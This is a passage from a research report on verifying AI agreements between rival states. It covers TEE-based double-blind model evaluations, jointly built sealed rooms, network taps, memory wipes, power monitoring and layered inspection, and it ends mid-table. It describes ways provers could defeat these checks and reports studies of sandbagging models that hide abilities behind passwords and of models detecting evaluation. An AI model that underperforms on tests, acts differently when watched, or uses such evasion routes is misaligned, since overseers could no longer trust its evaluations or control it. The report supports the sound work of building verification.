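According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, every outside test before 2026 forced one side to take a risk, because either the developer had to send its model to the evaluator or the evaluator had to send its questions to the developer.

Cryptography alone does not yet offer a practical way to keep both the model's weights and the test questions secret. A zero-knowledge proof of inference hides the weights, but the prover has to read the questions to run the model on them. Secure multi-party computation can hide both, but Allen and colleagues report that a leading system needs about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a 500-token reply would take almost two days. Tests so far have relied on trusted execution environments (TEEs) instead.

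### A test inside a protected chip

A TEE encrypts the memory that a program uses, with keys that the machine's operator never holds. The chip also contains a private signing key, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check its signatures. A test could go as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a test program that loads a model, asks it questions, marks the answers and outputs one result. Both inspect the source code and work out the hash that the finished program should have.
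2. A machine starts the program inside a TEE, and the chip hashes the software it has loaded. This hash is the measurement.
3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the TEE. The chip signs a statement that contains the public key, the measurement and a random number from whoever is checking.
4. Each side checks the statement. If it is satisfied, it encrypts its secret with the public key and sends it in. The prover sends the weights and the verifier sends the questions.
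5. The program decrypts both, hashes them and runs the test.
6. The chip signs a second statement, which ties the result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the program. Only this statement leaves.
7. The TEE shuts down and erases its memory.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the three parts of the check in step 4. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the measurement must match the approved program, and the random number must be the one the checker has just sent. Without the check on the random number, a cheater could replay an old statement from an honest session. After the test, the verifier can compare the model's hash with the prover's earlier commitment.

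In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried to cheat a similar system. They altered the program 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the output 100 times, and the checks detected every change.

Both sides still have to limit what the result can reveal. A six-digit score can carry about 20 bits, so a dishonest test program could use it to leak a small piece of the weights. A pass or fail carries only one bit. The prover can detect this kind of leak by reading the program, but it cannot read the questions, so a verifier could fill the test with questions about the prover's training data instead of weapons. As with a secret list of pathogens, experts both states accept could inspect the questions and sign them.

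### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from the University of Cambridge. Its protocol adds stages before and after the test. Before the test, a TEE can compress a large model and sign a statement that the smaller version came from it. After the test, the developer can serve the model to the public from a TEE that loads only weights whose hash matches that of the tested model. Each user then receives a signed statement that links the reply to the model and its test result.

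The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE with no GPU access. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising news and responding to toxic messages. They compared it with a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU.

| | In the TEE, 4-bit | On a GPU without a TEE, 16-bit |
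|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Score on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU multiplied the cost by 21.7, which is the headline figure Schnabl and colleagues give. The TEE multiplied it by another 2.2, so the total was about 48 times the cost of using a GPU without a TEE. They expected a version on suitable GPUs to reduce the total overhead to as little as five times.

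The lower knowledge score matters more for an agreement than the cost. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to compression and a shorter limit on text length. If the agreed limit on the score were 55%, the compressed model would pass and the original would fail. A signed statement that the compressed model came from the original would not help, so the verifier should insist on testing the version the state uses.

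### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Nvidia's H100 has its own TEE, which OpenMined has used in two rounds of pilots. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the first, run in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It used only public material, with GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions.

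The trial was meant to find out whether two organisations could agree on a test at all. A researcher wrote the test program using invented stand-ins for the model and data. Both organisations then reviewed the program, signed it and released their files to an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The whole process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on one call, and only 71 seconds of that was machine time. The researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer of a secret model would want to hide.

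The pilot of August 2026 used model weights and test questions that were actually secret. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google DeepMind. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the replies.

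Both tests ran on H100s in Google's cloud, so Google physically controlled the machines that held the evaluators' questions. Only the chips' protections and Google's good conduct kept it from reading the questions. This arrangement was reasonable for a company that had volunteered for the test. A state that tested its rival's model in the rival's data centre would be in the same position as the evaluators, but with much less reason to expect good conduct.

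### What the protection costs on current GPUs

The slowdown is now small in some tests. Allen and colleagues found that it was under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured a slowdown of 4–8% on H100s, which shrank as the chip handled more text at once. But *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that users waited about 21% longer for replies from one model and 27–30% longer for another.

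Differences in software explain some of this spread. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing doesn't slow calculations inside the GPU. The delay comes from encrypting the commands and data sent to the GPU, and the traffic between GPUs. In one experiment, a program sent the GPU 181 separate commands for each step of text generation, and took 2.4 times as long with the protection on as with it off. When the program bundled the commands into one, the protection made it only 4% slower. Inference on up to eight of Nvidia's B200 chips lost 1–3% of its speed with good settings and 30–40% with poor ones. Training on eight chips lost 10–13%.

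Even a loss of 40% would hardly matter for a test that runs for a few hours. The model's size is a harder problem. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at two bytes each, and a B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so the model would need 11 B200s, but a typical server holds eight. Asad and Grunseid did not measure anything larger than one server, and *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that current TEEs are generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes. Compressing the model would make it fit but might change its score.

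Nvidia is extending attestation to whole racks of chips, which would remove part of this obstacle. But both sides have to trust every added chip, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between many GPUs could reveal secrets about the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published before the Gemini pilot, called for "significant efficiency improvements" before such tests would suit frontier models. A test of a small model does not show that those improvements have been made.

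### Why a rival should not rely on the signature

An attested test depends entirely on the manufacturer's signing keys. Allen and colleagues point out that the protocol would not stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid signatures for a fake TEE. If the manufacturer were American, the US government might be able to read a Chinese model during a test, or forge a passing result for an American one. The Chinese government might likewise be able to read American models or forge results for Chinese ones if the manufacturer were Chinese.

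The two states could run the same test on chips from both countries, but as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge, this makes the result harder to forge and the secrets easier to steal. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of chip has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the other. A forger has to compromise both to produce matching false results, so the probability of forgery falls from 10% to 1%. A spy needs to compromise only one, so the probability of a leak rises from 10% to 19%.

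TEEs are also vulnerable to physical attack. Manufacturers design them to resist hostile software, such as a corrupted operating system, and do not promise protection against someone who tampers with the machine. Allen and colleagues add that designers of newer server TEEs gave up some physical protection for speed and larger memory. Researchers with physical access have broken such protections. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop physical attackers, which now looks too optimistic. Commercial users rely on the cloud company to guard the building, but under an agreement the guards would work for the prover. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it, which the verifier would then have to trust.

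The program inside the TEE can also have flaws that its reviewers missed, and a correct measurement shows only that the approved program is running. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes recent break-ins at two companies that sell inference inside TEEs. Neither attacker had to break the chip, because one company had left a server in a mode that bypassed the protection and the other had a flaw in its approved code. Outside reviewers had read that code and warned about part of the problem, but they missed the steps that the attacker used.

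These weaknesses matter much less when a company and an evaluator both want the test to succeed. Between rivals, a signed result from a TEE is useful supporting evidence, but a state should not rely on a TEE to protect its best model or its classified questions.

### A room with machines from both sides

Cankaya avoids the need for both sides to trust the same digital chip. The tests would run in a sealed room in the prover's data centre, on at least three small computer clusters: one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one from a third party. The clusters would use different hardware and software from different suppliers, so that one flaw would be unlikely to affect them all. The room has an air gap, with no connection to the outside except a few controlled optical fibres.

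Cankaya designed the room to re-run samples of a state's past AI work, but it can run any program, including a test of a new model:

1. Optical splitters send identical copies of the weights, the questions and the test program to every cluster. The simplest splitter consists of glass fibres fused together, which both sides can inspect under a microscope.
2. Instructions enter through a one-way link. The receiving end contains no laser, so it has no normal means of sending a signal back.
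3. Each cluster runs the test separately.
4. The clusters compare results. If they differ, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.
5. If they agree, the prover's equipment converts the light signal into an electrical one and sends it out again as fresh light, at a changed time. This removes any secret message hidden in the signal's timing or colour. The verifier's device receives a copy of the new signal, to confirm that the prover has not changed the result.

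Each side can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy calculation, controlled by a small, simple device it made itself. The only parts both sides have to inspect are the splitters, one-way links and walls. This follows the principle of the nuclear information barrier, except that each side runs its own copy of the computer.

The drawback of this arrangement is that every cluster receives both the prover's weights and the verifier's questions. Encryption no longer protects these secrets from the other side's hardware, so secrecy depends on the air gap and on never letting the machines leave intact. Cankaya warns that even a leak of fewer than ten bits to the verifier could matter. However, the room may be as small as three server racks, which makes it far easier to guard than a whole data centre.

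The questions need equal protection, but the room is in the prover's building. Two states could choose a neutral site instead, though the prover would then have to move its weights there. Cankaya prefers a room in each facility, although more rooms mean more places where something could leak. Installing and powering the machines without opening a hidden channel is still an open problem.

A prover that expected to fail could also make its own cluster disagree to block the result. It might blame a fault once, but an agreed limit on faults would stop it from doing so repeatedly. Unintentional disagreements are less of a problem for a pass-or-fail verdict than for an exact comparison of every token, because small rounding differences would change the verdict only when the score was close to the pass mark.

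| | TEE with attestation | Jointly built room |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chips | Both sides trust one manufacturer and its keys | Each side trusts its own |
| Physical security | The operator does not tamper with the chip | Guards, sensors and inspections catch tampering and leaks |
| Software | The approved program has no serious flaw | The clusters do not all share the same flaw |
| Where the secrets are readable | Inside one protected environment | On every side's machines, behind the air gap |
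| Practical experience | Tests with real secrets in 2026 | A design on paper |

Neither state can prove that a modern chip has no hidden flaw. The room avoids the need for that proof by relying on the states to guard a small space, which both have long experience of doing. That makes the room the better basis for a test between rivals, even though it is much further from use.

### A genuine result may not be a valid one

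Suppose the test runs exactly as agreed, in a TEE or a sealed room, and the model scores 20%. The result is genuine if this model gave these answers to these questions, but it is valid only if 20% reflects what the model can do. Bicakci makes this distinction for grant applications marked by AI, where attestation can show that the right model applied the right marking scheme to an unaltered application, but not that the mark was fair.

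Jin and colleagues warn that a proof that a safeguard ran is not a proof of safety. Their proof that a safety filter had checked a chatbot's messages was sound, but the filter recognised only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test data.

A state that wants its model to score low can train it to do so. In *AI Sandbagging*, Van der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Such a model would fail the verifier's test even though every answer came from the committed weights, and its owner could restore the hidden abilities by entering the password. Keeping the test questions secret gives little protection, because the model can learn to fail a whole subject.

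A model may also behave differently under test without anyone having planned it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. A sealed room hides the questions from the prover's staff but not from the model. A model that recognises the questions as a test could answer more cautiously than it would for an ordinary user.

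The conditions of the test can lower the score too. A model may do much better with more time to reason, or with software that lets it search documents and run programs. Cankaya therefore proposes that states commit to this software along with the weights. An air-gapped room has no live internet, so a test there would probably understate what an agent that depends on websites can do.

All these errors lower the score. A model cannot fake correct answers to hard, unpublished questions, so a high score is good evidence that it exceeds the limit. But an agreement that caps dangerous abilities relies on low scores to show compliance, and a low score is much weaker evidence that a model is within the limit.

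The verifier can narrow the gap by trying harder to draw the abilities out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that further training on a few good example answers often restored abilities hidden behind a password. The agreed program could include such training before the test, and Schnabl and colleagues note that their design can accommodate fine-tuning. The prover would have to accept a longer test and a program that briefly makes its model more dangerous, and the retrained copy would have to be erased afterwards. The verifier would have to supply example answers as well as questions, and in a test about weapons those answers could be the most sensitive material in the room.

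## How would the techniques work together under an agreement?

Every proof about a training run, an answer or a finished model covers only computing that the prover has declared. A state could pass all of these checks and still train a banned model on chips it never mentioned. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into four tasks:

- Confirm that declared models and outputs came about as claimed.
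- Confirm that declared models, data and code have the required properties.
- Account for everything that known AI data centres do.
- Confirm that nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could break the rules.

### Computing that nobody declared

The verifier would start looking for hidden data centres by comparing the number of chips that factories have sold with the number that states have declared. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that computing is suited to this because it can be measured and only a few companies have much of it. Intelligence services and whistleblowers would then help to find any missing chips. Electricity use is one clue, since 5,000 H100s, with cooling and networking, draw about 7 megawatts, roughly as much as 6,000 American homes.

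Even a small hidden stock of chips can be valuable. In *Plan A*, a list of research questions from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen's (2026) best guess is that AI progress would be about six times slower with a tenth of the computing, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. By that estimate, a secret project with a tenth of a rival's chips would advance at about a sixth of the rival's pace. Larsen adds that the group remains very uncertain about how well secret projects would do.

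A state could also spread a secret run over many small sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published both the draft treaty and Cankaya's paper, tried to prevent this by limiting the speed of connections between unmonitored clusters. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, the treaty's drafters chose 25 gigabits per second, which is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any home internet connection. At that speed, sending one full set of corrections for Llama 3.1 405B takes over four minutes, so in a run of a million steps, communication alone would take about eight years. Exchanging corrections only once every 100 steps would cut this to a month. Methods for doing so exist, but developers have tested them mainly on smaller models.

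*Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which no government can enforce it. An agreement would have to set its limits above that point.

In a known data centre, the verifier can measure how much electricity the chips use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current with a coil that fits around a power cable. A program learned only from examples of permitted work (idling and inference). It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording in which the chip was training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with permitted inference, the program detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

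It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each chip in a 100,000-chip data centre produced false alarms at that rate, the verifier would receive about 11,000 an hour, so it would have to combine readings from many chips before acting.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three use technology and three rely on people.

| Layer | What it could detect | How a state might defeat it |
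|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Work that the chip's own logs show but the state did not declare | Tamper with the chips, or have their maker do so |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that declared work does not explain | Keep secret work inside a group of chips that has no taps |
| Power meters and other analogue sensors | More computing than the declared work requires | Disguise the power use of secret work |
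| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that a member of staff knows about | Employ few people and choose loyal ones |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Train staff to lie consistently |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres, secret purchases and orders | Keep good secrecy |

The layers can make up for one another's weaknesses. If a chip maker has built a hidden switch into its chips, a tap made by another company may still record the secret traffic. If the secret work stays inside one server, a tap will not detect it, but a power meter might. An engineer who knows about a hidden data centre can report it even though it contains no monitoring devices.

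The sensor layer also needs a way to check the state's declarations. Machines that the verifier trusts re-run a sample of the declared work and estimate how much computing all of it required. The verifier compares this total with an estimate based on power use, and a gap suggests undeclared work.

Baker and colleagues believe that a full version of any single layer could verify compliance by itself. This seems optimistic for layers that rely on devices attached to known chips. Those devices give no information about chips elsewhere, so these layers also depend on a reliable chip count.

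Whistleblowing works best against large projects. Suppose each person involved has a 0.2% chance of reporting a violation (an invented figure). With 1,000 people, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 86%.

With 50 people, it is only about 10%. AI systems could therefore weaken this layer by taking over more of the research, since a secret project would then need fewer people.

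### When the layers fail together

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent". If they were completely independent, the verifier could multiply their failure rates. Three layers that each miss 10% of violations would all miss the same one with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

But suppose that half of each layer's failures have the same cause, such as a corrupt team that installs all the devices. All three layers then fail together 5% of the time, so a violation is 50 times more likely to escape than the multiplication suggests. Adding another layer with the same weakness hardly helps:

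| Layers | Chance of missing a violation if failures are independent | Chance if a shared cause disables all technical layers 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Three technical layers | 0.1% | 5% |
| Four technical layers | 0.01% | 5% |
| Three technical layers and a whistleblower programme that misses half of violations | 0.05% | 2.5% |

Although the whistleblower programme is unreliable, it adds more protection here than a fourth technical layer that works 90% of the time. Bribing the installers could defeat that layer along with the other three, but it would not stop engineers from reporting a violation.

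The three layers that rely on people (whistleblowing, interviews and spying) also share weaknesses. A state that gives secret work only to a few loyal staff weakens whistleblowing and interviews, and leaves foreign spies fewer people to recruit.

Layers can also fail together because one depends on another. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trained a model while the power monitor was learning what permitted work looked like, the monitor could later miss hidden training. The verifier could prevent this by re-running the work declared for that period. But a prover that had found a way to defeat that check would then defeat the power monitor too.

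Failure rates engineers measure in ordinary tests will also be too low, because a state that has rehearsed its attacks will cheat only when it expects every layer to fail.

### Following one request through MIRI's design

Cankaya describes how a network tap and later checks could work as one system. The system records evidence of everything and examines only a random sample. Suppose a user sends a prompt to a monitored group of a few hundred chips:

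1. The prompt enters over an optical fibre and the reply leaves the same way, mixed with file transfers and other users' traffic. A network tap copies all of it.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in batches, signs the hashes and sends them to both sides. It is a simple circuit that runs no software and does not interpret the traffic, so an attacker has little to exploit. It sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Each side notes when the hashes arrive.
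3. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what each range of hashes represents. One entry might describe the reply to this request.
5. Later, perhaps after months, the verifier picks random hashes and challenges the prover to explain them.
6. The prover loads the matching traffic into the sealed evaluation room, along with the details needed to repeat the work exactly. These include the weights, the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests that the chips processed together.
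7. Each side's machines check the traffic against the hashes and re-run the model. They then check that the work was inference, that the model was an approved one and that nobody used it for a banned purpose.
8. If the machines agree, the room releases a result. When they find no problem, the result contains only the challenged hashes. Otherwise it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

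Each side controls its AI chips in the room with a small device that gives the chips the prompt but not the prover's claimed answer, so a corrupted chip can't copy that answer.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the room. Cankaya imagines 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's speed for a model with 13 billion parameters, another 100 chips could produce proofs for about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If all the proofs were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

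Whether this is enough depends on the rule being checked. If all requests take equal computing, 0.028% of them corresponds to about 56 chips. At half the peak speed of H100s, those chips would need about 14 months to perform 10^24 FLOP, so they could hide little training. But 0.028% is almost 5 million requests a day, which could be enough for a large disinformation campaign. Cankaya considers using approved models for banned purposes the hardest violation to catch.

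The taps must also cover every way data can leave, since a prover could try to send it past them by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya would use jammers and filters to keep these hidden channels below about a kilobit per second, because blocking them completely is much harder. At that speed, smuggling out the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 205 years, but a 20 MB set of LoRA changes would take only two days.

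### Wiping the memory

Memory wipes are a further check on hidden work. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data, which the machine cannot compress, then requests randomly chosen pieces and measures how quickly they arrive. If a secret checkpoint is still in memory, some of the random data will not fit. If the checkpoint takes up 5% of the memory, 90 requests would have a 99% chance of exposing the missing data.

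After the wipe, the prover reloads only approved weights, which the verifier can check against their commitments. The wipe is useful even if it uncovers no hidden data, because it erases anything a secret training run had stored in that memory.

The prover could cheat by keeping some of the random data on another machine and fetching it when asked. A machine can read its own memory in about 0.1 microseconds but needs one or two microseconds to fetch data from a neighbour. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet shown that a verifier can reliably detect this difference over a data centre's network. Disconnecting the machine during the test would avoid the problem.

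Speed is the main limitation of memory wipes. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a whole group of chips would take tens of minutes, and wiping its solid-state drives would take hours. The chips can't do other work during that time, so the prover would want as few wipes as possible.

Wipes are more effective when the connections are slow. If each rack could receive only 10 MB per second, reloading an 810 GB checkpoint would take over 22 hours. A state trying to continue a secret run despite daily wipes would spend nearly all its time reloading.

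### New hardware or more inspectors

Cankaya wants equipment that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. The scheme by Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative relies more on new construction, combining purpose-built monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified.

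Guarding one shared data centre would be easier than guarding an evaluation room in every facility, and both sides could inspect it during construction. But the prover's secrets might then have to leave its own buildings. Purpose-built hardware could provide stronger evidence than adapted equipment, but the states would have to wait for it.

Scher and Thiergart argue that states don't always have to wait for technology that isn't ready, because they can often use greater access instead, such as physical inspections of data centres. For example, if nobody has built a trustworthy device to limit the traffic between racks of chips, inspectors could unplug the cables and check that they stay unplugged.

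Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, where they X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, and neither side needed to see inside the other's factory.

Data centres are harder to check from outside, because someone can carry out a banned model on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors would have to go in, where they could learn more secrets. MIRI's design itself depends on people who watch the cables and record who enters the building, so the choice between technology and physical inspection is not all-or-nothing. Physical access can most easily make up for missing technology when the rule is simple, such as keeping certain chips switched off.

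### Check inference only, or training as well?

David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, says that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, with inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown. Better tools would let the data centres restart. Researchers disagree about which tools to focus on.

Lui contrasts inference-only verification, which would support a complete pause on training, with training verification, which could let some training continue by checking that it stays within agreed limits.

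AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, includes a plan that starts with inference-only verification and adds verified training later. A comment on the online version of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* similarly recommends auditing finished models until training verification is ready.

The main argument for starting with inference is that it is easier to check. During a complete pause on training, approved weights should never change, so a verifier can compare hashes. If some training is allowed, the verifier has to establish that the weights changed only in permitted ways. Inference also needs simpler monitoring equipment. A few hundred chips can answer prompts with their heaviest traffic staying inside the group, so a tap on the group's outside link is enough. For training, the monitored group might have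 to include every chip in the run, or the taps would have to handle much faster links.

Verifiers might not need to examine the traffic. Training requires chips to exchange huge sets of corrections, while inference mostly sends text. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. Such limits reveal fewer secrets than taps, since the verifier only needs to know how much data passes. Anthropic also suggests that its proofs of inference could help verify rules that slow AI development.

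Reinforcement learning weakens this argument because much of it is inference. A model attempts many tasks, a program grades the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the best ones. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per weight and training on it about 6. If a developer generates 100 attempts and trains on the best 10, inference accounts for

(2 × 100) ÷ (2 × 100 + 6 × 10) ≈ 77%

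of the operations. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, explains that the effects of growing inference depend heavily on whether it serves outside users or forms part of a training programme inside the laboratory.

The attempts are also text, which can be sent over a slow connection. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore concludes that limits on communication might not slow reinforcement learning much, and that current prototypes for verifying inference would probably be ineffective. It proposes stricter measures. Wiping memory every few minutes would erase a new checkpoint before the developer could finish uploading it to the inference servers. Re-running a sample of outputs could reduce hidden channels to less than 0.01% of capacity, too little to smuggle out the attempts.

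*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that any one of its measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that finding ways around them would take at least a year. Governments could use that year to build better checks. But the estimate assumes that AI systems would not do rapid research, and the developers under the pause would own the systems best able to do it. Wiping every few minutes would also be impossible if each wipe takes tens of minutes, as Cankaya estimates.

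Without smuggling anything, a state might still be able to use monitored chips to help train a secret model. It could give an approved model millions of mathematics problems, declare every reply as ordinary inference, and train the secret model elsewhere on the best replies. Re-running the inference would reveal nothing wrong. The benefit would be limited, however, because reinforcement learning normally repeats the process with the improved model, and the monitored chips could not run that model without failing a check of its weights. The state would have to generate later replies on its hidden chips, so the benefit would depend largely on how many of those it has.

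Training verification does not solve this problem either, since the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does not yet cover reinforcement learning.

The main advantage of training verification is political. A complete pause would also stop training that makes models safer or adapts them to harmless uses, and states might abandon an agreement that gave them no lawful way to improve their models. Lui does not want work on inference checks to stop, but warns against relying almost entirely on them. That warning seems justified, because a pause would be hard to maintain if nobody knew how to relax it.

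In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to slow AI development without banning training. Each company would log all its computing and shift most of it away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, that research falls from 66% of the company's computing to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They concede that ordinary logs would be unreliable given the pressure to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all computing, a state with 200,000 H100s could misreport the work of 12,000 of them. At half their peak speed, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about two days, so the method is much better suited to a gradual slowdown than to a strict limit on individual training runs.

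All these approaches leave large data centres running. Larsen cites an objection by Tom Davidson, who compares the restricted chips to "dry tinder" because a state could quickly redirect them to AI research if the agreement collapsed. An agreement could instead limit the number of chips, which Larsen considers easier to enforce. States would then have less computing power to account for and less to redirect, but they would give up much of the income and other benefits that inference-only verification is meant to preserve.

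## How ready are the techniques, and what should be built first?

A technique can work well in a laboratory and still be no use under an agreement between rivals. Five levels of readiness capture the difference, and a technique has to pass each test before it counts as reaching the next level:

- Idea: someone has published a design, but nobody has built a complete working version.
- Laboratory prototype: a working version has passed its designers' own tests.
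- Test at frontier scale: it has worked on a model or group of chips as large as those the leading developers use.
- Test against hostile experts: outsiders with the access a state would have tried to defeat it and failed.
- Acceptance by two rival states: both have agreed to rely on it to check each other.

| Technique | Level reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and commitments | Test against hostile experts | Cryptographers have studied SHA-256 for over two decades without finding two files with the same hash |
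| Re-running training | Laboratory prototype | Exact repetition worked for 7 billion parameters on eight chips, but attackers defeated the original proof-of-learning |
| Re-running inference | Laboratory prototype | Prototypes can check replies from open models despite rounding differences |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Laboratory prototype | FlashProve handled 400 billion parameters, but proves one token per request by default |
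| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Laboratory prototype for fine-tuning, idea for a whole run | The largest model in a proved fine-tuning step had 13 billion parameters |
| Inferring compute or data from finished weights | Laboratory prototype | Most tests for a single document barely beat guessing |
| Fingerprints of weights | Laboratory prototype | Few errors on public models, but deliberate changes have removed fingerprints |
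| Testing a secret model in a TEE | Laboratory prototype | Google DeepMind's pilot used a small model, and researchers have broken TEEs by physical attack |
| Power monitoring | Laboratory prototype | Kimpson detected disguised training, but nobody else has tried to fool the monitor |
| Network taps, memory wipes and the jointly built room | Idea | Cankaya's design, with parts now under development |
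| On-site inspection | Acceptance by two rival states | American and Russian inspectors checked each other's missile sites, but not data centres |

Only hashing and inspection have moved beyond the laboratory, and neither was invented for AI. FlashProve comes closest to frontier scale, but its test model's weights would take up about 0.8 TB at two bytes each, compared with several terabytes for the most powerful models.

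Hostile testing has just begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a testbed run by the startup Lucid Computing, which has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan, and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo is building a pilot system that uses network taps to re-run inference on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Both companies hope to supply such systems, so the attacking team's independence matters.

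### Ansari's ratings

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing models in use. They include zero-knowledge proofs and TEEs as well as everyday controls, such as usage records, output filters and limits on how many requests a customer can send. Fifteen have a commercial foundation, meaning that a major provider already uses the underlying technology in a product. Ansari based this finding on the May 2026 documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

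Commercial products that checks could be built on are still far from finished checks. For example, several providers offer tools that test a model and report its score, but none signs the result cryptographically, so a reader has to trust the report.

Ansari also judged how each mechanism would hold up against developers, operators, users and people who fine-tune a model, each with low, medium or high capability. Against a highly capable state that operates the model itself, Ansari rated seventeen mechanisms inadequate and the other three partly protective: TEE attestation, signatures on a model's use of tools, and limits on requests. Most of the seventeen run on a provider's platform, which a state can avoid by using its own machines. The rating for request limits seems generous, since a state with enough chips of its own does not need a provider's permission to send more requests.

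A second rater independently rated the readiness of seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. The two agreed on five and differed by one step on the others. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here the raters agreed 71.4% of the time, and the published kappa implies that chance would have produced about 38.8%:

(71.4 − 38.8) ÷ (100 − 38.8) ≈ 0.53.

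Ansari mainly cites a version that penalises small disagreements less, which gives 0.74. With only seven mechanisms, changing one rating would move that figure by about 0.13. Nobody re-rated the judgements about different opponents, so the finding that nothing is adequate against a state comes from one person's assessment. That finding is still plausible, because a state's ability to run models on its own machines does not depend on fine distinctions between ratings.

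Some ratings are already out of date. In September Ansari classed zero-knowledge proofs of inference as needing research and roughly five to ten years away, noting that they had been demonstrated only for small models. FlashProve appeared less than two months later, though the computing overhead that Ansari also cited remains a barrier.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an earlier companion study, covered twenty hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most were the least mature. It put TEEs in the research stage, whereas the September study put them two to three years away. The ratings differ because the April one was for TEEs that would be strong enough for governance, while the September one was for the availability of the underlying technology.

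### How long would it take?

Chips with built-in metering have one of the longest timetables. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that they would take another 4 years to become widespread enough. The total would be 5.5 to 8 years, or about 6.5 to 10 if governments first spent a year or two agreeing on the design.

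| What would be ready | Estimate | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation in commercial inference services | 2–3 years | Ansari |
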